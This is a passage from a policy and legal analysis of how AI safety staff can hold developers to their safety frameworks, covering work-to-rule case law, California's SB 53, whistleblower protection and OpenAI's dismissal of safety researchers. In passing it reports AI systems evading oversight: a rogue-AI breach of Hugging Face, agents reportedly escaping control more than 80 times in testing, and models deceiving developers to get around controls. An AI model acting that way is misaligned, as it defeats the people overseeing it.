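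But removing a rule can take a long time and damage trust in the company. Anthropic has promised to log every change on its website and in the policy, and it publishes marked-up comparisons for most versions. Its Board must approve any amendment. In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0, so that revision took about a year, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, partly because the company had let them believe that its promise to pause was binding.

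This deterrent has slowed changes, but it did not prevent the largest one. Companies also choose what to put in their change logs. Adler complained in 2025 that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI had published a list of twelve key changes to its framework, but the list did not include that one.

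If amending a rule is slow and public while reinterpreting it is quick and quiet, a company under pressure has a reason to reinterpret it. Staff can weaken that incentive by asking for the interpretation in writing. When OpenAI put its reading of the autonomy clause into a system card, outsiders could compare it with the framework. Five months later, after the company's models had reportedly operated on their own for days, they could quote that reading to the company.

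Loosening a rule does not always reduce safety. If six months between evaluations produces better tests, the staff who exposed the problem with the three-month deadline helped improve safety. The risk is greatest with promises that are possible but expensive to keep, like the pause, because a company can claim that they are impractical. Staff run less risk when they insist on work that is demanding but plainly feasible, such as the elicitation techniques that Anthropic's testers had left out, because the company would have had to announce that it preferred weaker tests in order to remove that requirement.

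## Does it matter that the rules are company policy and not a contract?

A company writes the rules in its own safety framework, can rewrite or ignore them without asking staff, and chooses who interprets them. Staff who insist on those rules seem worse placed than a union with a contract. If a contract required a full round of tests for every new version of a model, the manager in the Friday case could not waive the round, and the company would have to keep the requirement until the union agreed to change it or the contract ran out. A dispute over what counted as a new version could go to an arbitrator, as the seniority dispute at Briggs & Stratton did.

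But a contract restricts the union too. Briggs & Stratton's workers had promised not to slow down, and a court held them to it. The classic campaigns also relied very little on negotiated terms. Verizon's technicians followed company procedures and government regulations, and railway crews followed their employer's rulebook. It would be nothing new for AI safety staff to rely on rules their employer wrote. In 1972 a British court had to decide whether workers who do so are breaching their own contracts.

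### The railway rulebook

*Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* arose when British railway unions, including the train drivers' union ASLEF, told their members to work to rule and to refuse overtime, Sunday shifts and work on rest days. The government wanted to order a ballot of the employees on their employer's offer. The Canadian law professor David Doorey explains in *The TTC and "Work to Rule"* (2011) that it could do so only if the employees were breaching their contracts. The unions asked how anyone could breach a contract by following the employer's own rules.

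One rule required drivers to satisfy themselves that the engine was in proper order before setting off. A driver could do this with a glance or take an hour, and if every driver took an hour, the trains could not keep to the timetable. Another rule required staff to make every effort to keep the trains running and prevent avoidable delay. The members ignored this rule while applying the engine rule with great care.

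The Court of Appeal held that the drivers broke their contracts by reading the works rules unreasonably and acting on that reading. The court treated the rules as guides to doing the job and not as contract terms in themselves, so employees had to read them reasonably, according to Brightmine's *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972), a summary for human resources staff. Lord Denning, the presiding judge, said that the rules had to fit together sensibly and that their meaning depended partly on how people had applied them.

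Denning also thought the motive mattered. Someone who followed the rules to the letter in good faith would do no wrong, but a group that did so to produce chaos could not defend itself by saying "I am only obeying the rule book". Lord Justice Buckley instead held that every employee implicitly promises to serve the employer faithfully, and that deliberately defeating the commercial purpose of the contract breaks that promise even if each act complies with the contract's wording.

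The court allowed employees to refuse work that was merely convenient for the employer. They could refuse to work on Sundays and rest days, even in order to obstruct, because their contracts did not oblige them to work then, but they had to work a ninth hour when the roster called for one.

If the tester in the Friday case has an English contract, then on Denning's reasoning a tester who runs the full week of tests because the model seems to need them does not breach it, but a team that runs them to win a concession does. Denning's point about fitting rules together would also count against the team. OpenAI's clause on non-disruptive recommendations and Google DeepMind's on balancing safety with innovation resemble the railway's rule against avoidable delay, and staff who ignored them would be following only part of the framework.

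Buckley's reasoning suits safety staff better. Drivers who stop the trains defeat the purpose of their contracts, because a railway employs them to run trains. A developer employs testers to find out what its models can do, so a week of thorough testing serves that purpose even if it delays a sale. Buckley added that an employer could not use the duty of faithful service to make anyone work unsafely. He meant danger on the railway, and no court is known to have extended the point to dangerous software.

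Doorey notes that people often cite the judgment as an example of judges inventing law to favour employers, since the workers were pursuing their own economic interests just as the railway was. Its approach still spread to Canada, where Ontario's definition of a strike includes concerted activity "designed to restrict or limit output". Cohere, one of the twelve developers with a published framework, has its headquarters in Ontario.

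In Britain the law may have become less strict since 1972. In Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, the law firm, which acts for trade unions, complains that Denning's test forced unions to hold ballots and give notice even for action that would not normally breach a contract. The firm presents a 2002 Privy Council ruling, in a case from Bermuda, as a change from that position. Google DeepMind's staff in London would still have to take the 1972 judgment seriously if they used the company's framework to press a demand.

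### When a policy binds the employer

The railway case dealt with what employees owe under the employer's rules. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which are headquartered in San Francisco, the main authority on what the employer owes is the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000).

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers that those who kept meeting its expectations would always have a job, though they might need retraining. The promise would last "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan, and the company told the managers that this condition was no "easy out". In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April because it wanted more flexibility. Sixty former managers sued, and the company never tried to prove in court that a change materially affecting its business plan had occurred. The eight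 managers who had not signed away their claims won in the trial court, and the case later reached the state's highest court.

Pacific Bell won there by four votes to three. The majority held that an employer may end such a policy on its own if the policy has run for a reasonable time, employees get reasonable notice, and the change doesn't affect vested benefits such as pensions. Pacific Bell's policy had lasted about six years, and the managers had at least five months' notice. They accepted the new terms by staying in their jobs. Until the policy ended, however, the company had to follow it, and the managers could have enforced it.

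The dissenting judges objected that this made a promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". Arizona's highest court had taken a similar view the year before, ruling that an employer needed its employees' agreement to make such a change. The California Supreme Court also gave employers a reason to write vague policies. The majority treated Pacific Bell's policy as having no fixed duration because nobody could reasonably measure when its condition had occurred, and this allowed the company to end it.

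A safety framework would probably get even less protection as a contract. California's courts ask whether employees reasonably understood a promise as creating an obligation towards them, and the promises discussed in *Asmus* gave employees direct benefits such as job security, severance pay or protection against demotion. A promise to test whether models can help people make biological weapons mainly benefits the public. A tester who sued over a skipped evaluation would struggle to show that the company had promised the evaluation to its staff. Even a tester who won that argument could not stop the company from changing the policy after reasonable notice.

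### What California's law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the frameworks legal weight that contract law probably doesn't. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, describes this as a company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write a framework covering topics the law lists, publish it and comply with it.

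Under the law, the company writes its own promises. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor: a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. As in *Asmus*, the company must follow its policy while it is in force but may change it.

Some duties come from the statute itself, and a company cannot remove them by amending its framework.

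| Duty under SB 53 | Can the company change it alone? | Could it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with its own framework | Yes, by amending the framework | Yes, if the framework contains a release gate |
| Review the framework at least once a year | No | No |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days | No | No, since publication can follow the change |
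| Publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model | No, but its framework shapes the risk assessments summarised there | Yes, until the report is ready |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Only the schedule | No |

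The fixed duties are mostly deadlines for paperwork. Staff could insist on them more confidently than on a company rule, because no executive can waive them, but most would not delay a launch. Some would also reveal little to the public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, so journalists could not use that law to obtain even a completely honest summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

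The duty to comply with the framework matters more in the Friday case. Before SB 53, a manager who waived a required round of tests risked embarrassment. If the framework the company published under SB 53 requires the round, a waiver could now put the company in violation of state law, and a written waiver would be evidence of the violation. The usual practice of carrying over old results would also be a weaker excuse than in the railway case, because Denning used past practice to interpret the rules, whereas SB 53 requires the company to comply with what it has published. No court is known to have decided how much past practice counts under the statute.

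Management can still lawfully amend the framework before the release. The National Law Review confirms that the deadline attached to a material change is 30 days, so a company whose internal procedures allowed it could amend the rule on Friday morning, release the model that afternoon and publish its reasons the following month. By contrast, Pacific Bell's managers had at least five months' warning before their policy ended. The amendment would at least leave a public record, and the company would have to justify dropping a test while that test was holding up the release. If the framework already lets an officer grant exceptions or decide which versions count as new, the company doesn't need an amendment.

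The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted each skipped test or each release as a separate violation, which is also unsettled. Staff cannot sue over a breach of the framework themselves, but they can report one to the Attorney General, with legal protections that depend on their role and on what they reasonably believe.

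### New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to the Californian law, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. More detailed frameworks could give staff who follow them literally more definite tasks to insist on, unless companies fill the extra pages with statements of intent.

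The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should do the work. It explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later.

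Under the Code, a company should have qualified outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Evaluators need adequate time before release, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days. In the invented timetable, the model came out on day 19. If the outside evaluators had access for 20 full days from day 1, the release would move to day 21, two working days later. Because the 20 days are a recommendation, a manager could defend a shorter period. A company also loses no time if it starts the evaluation early, as Anthropic did when METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2.

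The Code also covers matters that companies' own frameworks often leave to management. Signatories must give their risk teams appropriate resources, keep them independent and let employees challenge risk decisions. If a reorganisation like the one reported at OpenAI left too few people to assess a model properly, staff could argue that it breached the Code, although what counts as "appropriate" is again a matter of judgement.

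The Code can also limit what a company is free to delete. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard by excluding more of its insiders. Signatories must now set a security goal that covers insider threats, so they have some choice about which insiders to guard against but could not exclude them all. Similarly, OpenAI's framework includes a six-monthly decision on updating its safety reports. OpenAI probably took this clause from METR's template, which is drawn mainly from the Code and has nearly the same interval and exceptions. OpenAI would still have the obligation if it removed the clause from its framework.

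### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach in February, in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, after the release of Astra, the group also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is much easier to check whether a promised document exists than whether a model has long-range autonomy. If the allegation is correct, staff who had insisted on the assessments before launch would have had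 an unusually strong case.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the breach of Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that a company must report under the law involve death, injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Under a literal reading, a company might not have to report a serious break-in. In August, after the breach, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

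Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

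OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial, but they suggest that a safety policy can create legal risk for a company outside the statute written to regulate such policies. A company that describes its precautions to customers and then skips them may have misled those customers, regardless of what SB 53 requires. An injunction could also affect a developer far more than a $1 million penalty, because a court could order the developer to change how it tests its models.

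Private groups have used the same unfair competition law because SB 53 gives them no right to sue over a breach. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, relying heavily on warnings by the companies' own leaders. They argue that the companies should stop, which is a much broader claim than that a company skipped a test.

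California is also still deciding how to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats those choices as important for other governments too. Nobody can be sure how strictly a court would read a framework until the Attorney General brings a case under the statute.

### Which document is the legal one?

A tester who wants to cite the law has to find the right document, which at OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

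The division matters because the best-known promises are in the voluntary documents. If a tester at OpenAI insists on a step that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, a manager can reply that skipping it breaks no law. The tester could answer that the public has relied on both documents, and Bonta's suit lends that answer some support. A court might also decide that a company cannot choose which of its safety policies counts as its framework under SB 53. For now, the tester's position is strongest when both documents require the step.

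Keeping the legal document general also lowers a company's legal risk, because the company promises less. Suppose one developer promises "a full round of tests for every new version" and another promises "testing appropriate to the risk". If both skip half the tests, the first has probably broken its framework, while the second can argue that half was appropriate. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a company facing a penalty would argue that it deserved clear notice of what the law required.

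It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has already had this effect. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for that revision a year earlier, before the law passed, and the company did not give the law as a reason. Some requirements also work against this effect. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, and the RAISE Act will require more detail, so a company cannot protect itself by publishing a one-page statement of general intentions. It can still describe its approach to every topic without committing to a particular test, number of attempts or minimum number of days.

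## What protection and bargaining power do safety staff have?

Most American employees, including safety staff in California, work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. Testers who hold up a release by insisting on a rule therefore need a law, a company promise or enough bargaining power to deter the employer from dismissing them. The law helps most when a tester reports a violation, and least when a whole team slows down to win a concession.

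### Acting together under US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that the law protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of their shop because the furnace had broken down in bitterly cold weather. The company had fired them for leaving without permission.

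The machinists would have been in a weaker position if they had stayed and worked at half speed. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, treats a slowdown as a partial strike and generally lets employers dismiss people for it. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), it upheld the dismissal of workers who had loaded fewer railway cars after a change in their pay. The reasoning is that people who slow down, unlike strikers, keep their wages while deciding for themselves how much of the job to do. A safety team that walked out on Friday might therefore have better protection than one that stayed and spent a week on tests, although an employer may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions.

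The team could answer that it is withholding nothing, since it is running tests that the framework requires. That argument is fair until the manager tells the testers to carry over the old results. After that, running the full round means refusing to do the job as instructed. The argument is also weaker if the company finds a message urging everyone to keep testing until management hires more people.

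Protection also depends on what the employees are worried about, because "mutual aid or protection" refers to their interests as employees. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the NLRB found that the Act did not protect nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. On that reasoning, testers who object to working nights before every launch have a protected complaint, but testers who fear only that a model might help terrorists may not. A campaign for more staff and longer deadlines would be legally safer than one for a later release, even if both had the same effect on the launch date.

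An employee who acts alone can sometimes claim the same protection. James Brown, a Detroit truck driver, refused to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty, and his employer fired him. His union's contract barred the company from requiring anyone to drive an unsafe vehicle. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a collective agreement is engaged in concerted activity, even when acting alone, because invoking the right continues the group effort that won it.

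A tester who refuses to sign because the framework requires more tests is in the same position as Brown, except that no group of employees bargained for the framework. The tester could still qualify for protection by acting with colleagues or on their behalf. The NLRB made this easier to show in August 2023, when it widened its reading of concerted activity and rolled back a narrower 2019 decision (OnLabor, 2023). The wider reading may not last. The Board, now under Republican leadership, has a quorum again and may reconsider several precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026).

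Some safety staff may fall outside the Act, because it excludes supervisors and the courts exclude managers. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that a university's professors were managers because they effectively set its academic policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would almost certainly count as a manager, and so would the company leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A tester who runs evaluations and reports the scores probably would not, since the Act covers professionals who exercise judgment in their own work. Staff who draft the framework, or whose recommendations leadership nearly always follows, are harder to classify, and their claim to protection weakens as their influence over policy grows.

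An employee who wins an unlawful dismissal case may gain little. The usual remedy is reinstatement and lost pay, minus what the employee earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher who finds an equally well-paid job within a month would recover about a month's salary, which would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

### Canada and Britain

Because Ontario's definition of a strike includes slowdowns, staff there can lawfully slow down only when they could lawfully strike. Otherwise, Doorey expects the labour board or a court to order an end to a work-to-rule if the employer complains. Whether testers at Cohere in Toronto were on strike would depend on whether they meant to restrict output or to finish the tests.

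British law offers more protection to people who follow the procedure. If a union holds a valid ballot and gives the employer notice, the employer generally may not dismiss employees for taking part in a strike or a work-to-rule. The dispute must mainly concern matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A few testers who agreed among themselves to slow down would be acting without a union ballot, and they might also be in breach of contract under the 1972 railway judgment.

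### Reporting a violation

Whistleblower law protects safety staff better than labour law does, but it protects them more when they disclose information than when they delay work. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include many of the people whom labour law might exclude for having too much influence.

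A frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground sets a high bar, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The tester in the Friday case would do better to rely on the first ground, since a large developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own published framework.

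If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. These rules do not require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

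An older section of California's Labor Code comes closer to protecting a work stoppage. It forbids employers to retaliate against anyone for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute. Suppose a company's published SB 53 framework requires a full round of tests, and a manager asks a tester to certify a round that never took place. The tester could refuse on the ground that signing would help the company break state law.

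But a California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have resulted in a violation. A tester who refuses to work could therefore lose the case over an ambiguous clause, whereas one who reports a suspected breach needs only reasonable cause. Many clauses in the frameworks depend on the company's own determination, so a cautious lawyer would probably tell the tester to report the problem and do the work under protest.

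No comparable federal law exists for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken, and would stop companies from using employment agreements to remove that protection. As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed it.

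### What the companies promise

Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy goes further than the statutes on one point. It protects employees from retaliation for refusing work that they reasonably believe would violate the framework. The policy became public in December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it covers only suspected noncompliance with the framework. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an expanded version with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

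The belief has to be reasonable but need not be correct, so an employee who misreads an ambiguous clause in good faith is still protected. This is more generous than the Labor Code. If a manager asked an employee to delete an awkward finding from a draft Risk Report, the employee could refuse, citing the policy's requirement to describe the remaining risk. Anthropic's promise not to punish the refusal would apply even if the Responsible Scaling Officer later ruled that the finding didn't belong in the report.

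Protection for refusing to break a rule does not cover a work-to-rule, in which testers do permitted work in the slowest permitted way. If the rules allow old test results to be carried over, a manager who asks for that is not asking for a violation, so a tester who insists on repeating the tests is not refusing to commit one. The protection is also hard to claim for testers who would drop their objection in exchange for a concession such as more hiring, because a sincere belief that a release violates the framework should not depend on what the company offers.

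An intermediate case is a team whose members all sincerely believe that the same shortcut is a breach. The wording protects each of them, however much their refusal delays the launch. Anthropic protects refusal more explicitly than its competitors do, but its framework contains few definite duties before a release, so its employees have fewer orders they could refuse as clear violations.

This promise is probably easier to enforce than the framework, because it directly benefits employees, as the promise of job security in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* did. An employee dismissed for a protected refusal could argue that Anthropic had to keep the promise while the policy was in force.

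OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a controversy over exit agreements that let the company threaten former employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not enforce such terms. Its policy protects people who raise concerns, but it is not known to give them a right to refuse work.

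Google's code of conduct likewise prohibits retaliation for reporting possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. Google is not known to have published a policy on refusing work that breaches its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's employment contract for researchers has barred them from sharing negative opinions about the company for life. Sofia Liguori made this public after resigning and found no other leading developer with a clause as restrictive. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts. British law already makes such a clause void where it would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but employees who aren't sure which disclosures are protected may still keep quiet.

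### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

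The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said that he had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

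Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee can mishandle confidential material while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has reason to keep its explanation short, since a detailed one might reveal more sensitive information or give the researchers something to dispute in court.

The case exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to METR. An employee who tells METR that the company skipped a test therefore depends on the company's permission to talk to METR. If the limits of that permission are vague, the company could dismiss the employee for crossing them, even though it invited METR in.

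None of the three is known to have refused work or slowed it down. The closest documented refusal in the industry was at Google in 2018 and did not involve a safety framework. According to Bloomberg, about nine influential engineers in the cloud division declined to build an air gap, a security feature Google needed to compete for sensitive military contracts, and management postponed it. Their success suggests that a few people can hold up a product if they are respected and hard to replace, and if the company wants to avoid a public argument. However, the engineers openly refused to build something, while safety staff working to rule would keep testing a product that others had already built.

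### How much bargaining power do they have?

The best-known collective action by AI staff came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as a sign that employees can have significant influence on management.

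The OpenAI employees who demanded their chief executive's return in 2023 did so under unusually favourable conditions. Nearly everyone took part, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the demand suited the company's investors as well as many employees who held shares. Safety staff who wanted to delay a release would be a small part of the workforce, and their demand might reduce the value of everyone's shares, including their own.

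Safety staff's bargaining power comes mainly from their scarce skills. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. Staff are also hard to replace because models change so fast that a new one may come out before a recruit has finished learning the job. A company may have only a handful of testers who know how to get dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and have the clearance to see the results.

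A small team can easily agree on a plan, but the company can also easily see who is slowing down. At United Airlines, hundreds of pilots stopped accepting voluntary flights, so the company could hardly deal with them individually. A manager with six testers can talk to all of them in an afternoon, reassign the most determined one to a research project and ask the others to finish the report. Reassignment is less newsworthy than dismissal and harder to challenge in court. An employee may keep the same salary and title for months without working on another release.

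Unvested shares also discourage safety staff from risking dismissal. AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over several years, and people who leave or lose their jobs usually forfeit any that haven't vested. Suppose a tester has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years. Being dismissed after one year for joining a work-to-rule campaign would cost the tester $1.5 million, while the campaign might delay one release by two weeks. Long-serving employees whose shares have vested and can be sold may be able to afford a dismissal that a recent recruit could not.

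Automation may gradually reduce the value of scarce skills. *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI has already eroded the power tech workers had a few years ago, and that they can find new leverage only through struggles at work. Organisers at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn that the time to unionise is now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. This argument seems even stronger for testers, since AI can already do part of testers' work. AI systems are also unlikely to join a campaign. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* points out that AIs would find it harder than people to develop leverage, even if they became equally important to the company.

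The staff's strongest protection is probably informal. Companies such as Anthropic attract researchers partly by presenting themselves as careful, so they could lose recruits and the trust of other employees if they dismissed a respected tester for insisting on the company's own rules. The damage would be greatest after an open refusal over a clear rule and much smaller after a slowdown, because the company could then say that the tester was not getting the work done.

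### Resigning, signing and reporting

Safety staff can put pressure on a company in ways other than work-to-rule, and most are easier for outsiders to understand. A resignation, for example, is public and can't be mistaken for slow work. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, the post announcing it drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Coxon was not on the safety staff and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought this resignation differed from earlier ones because colleagues supported it publicly. One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

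Resigning uses up all of an employee's bargaining power at once. The employee loses access to the tests, unvested shares and any say in the next release, and a less worried successor may take over. This is the main argument for staying and refusing objectionable work until the company changes course or dismisses the employee, which would make the conflict obvious to everyone. But a company that anticipates this can leave the employee in an unimportant post and wait for a better reason to dismiss them. Few later resignations are likely to reach as many people as Coxon's, because the novelty will wear off.

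Open letters are less risky for the people who sign them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). It asked the US government to act so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). An employer can hardly single out a thousand people. Because the petition appealed to the government, it also did not set signers directly against their own managers or put any particular release at risk.

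A tester who finds that a test was skipped could be most effective by reporting it to an outside evaluator who works within the company, because that evaluator can check the claim and publish a conclusion. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI urged the company to keep its promise to let such evaluators in. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is unclear how freely employees may talk to these groups.

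| Form of pressure | Protection in California | Likely effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Work-to-rule by a team that wants a concession | Weak, since the NLRB may treat it as a partial strike | A short delay, if management allows it |
| Refusal to take part in breaking the published framework | Good if the act would in fact break the law | A delay until someone else signs |
| Report to the Attorney General | Strong for safety staff with reasonable cause | None at first, though an investigation may follow |
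| Report to an outside evaluator | None under SB 53, so it depends on the company's rules | Indirect, through what the evaluator publishes |
| Open letter | Uncertain if it concerns the public and not working conditions | None on a particular release |
| Resignation | Not needed, but unvested shares are lost | None, unless the person is very hard to replace |

A tester can combine several of these. They could ask for the manager's waiver in writing, record the missing test in the report and then tell the Attorney General, all without slowing down their work. This would probably expose more than a work-to-rule could, with far better legal protection.

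### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union could give staff a contract to rely on, as James Brown had, but few tech workers belong to one. Steinhorn cites official US figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical occupations are unionised, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere. He attributes the gap partly to good pay and share options. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and the activities of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, are giving Silicon Valley employees new reasons to organise.

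According to *The Tech Workes Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026), more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2026 to refuse any classified work for the Pentagon, and DeepMind's staff in Britain decided to unionise the following month. The union will represent all 1,200 London employees if more of them vote for it than against. The organisers hope that over half will vote. If 601 did and 301 of them said yes, the union would win recognition with the active support of a quarter of the office, which is rather little for a campaign that depends on everyone joining in.

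The organisers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or mass surveillance. They told Steinhorn that Google DeepMind would let the union negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. British law partly supports the company's position, because a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything further requires the employer's consent.

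That limit applies to what the company must discuss, and the union may still ask for more. It could probably also ballot for industrial action over a conscience clause, because a right to refuse certain tasks would be a term of employment. A demand that Google cancel a military contract would be harder to defend as an employment dispute. Similarly, a rule that no employee has to certify an incomplete safety evaluation would concern employees' duties, whereas a requirement that Google test every model for a month would concern how it runs its business.

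American law similarly requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but not over decisions at the core of the business, such as which products to sell. If a union at a US company won a contract clause on incomplete evaluations, a single tester who honestly and reasonably invoked it could claim protection under *City Disposal*. The tester would have no such claim if the same wording appeared only in a safety framework.

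### Would organised staff push for safety?

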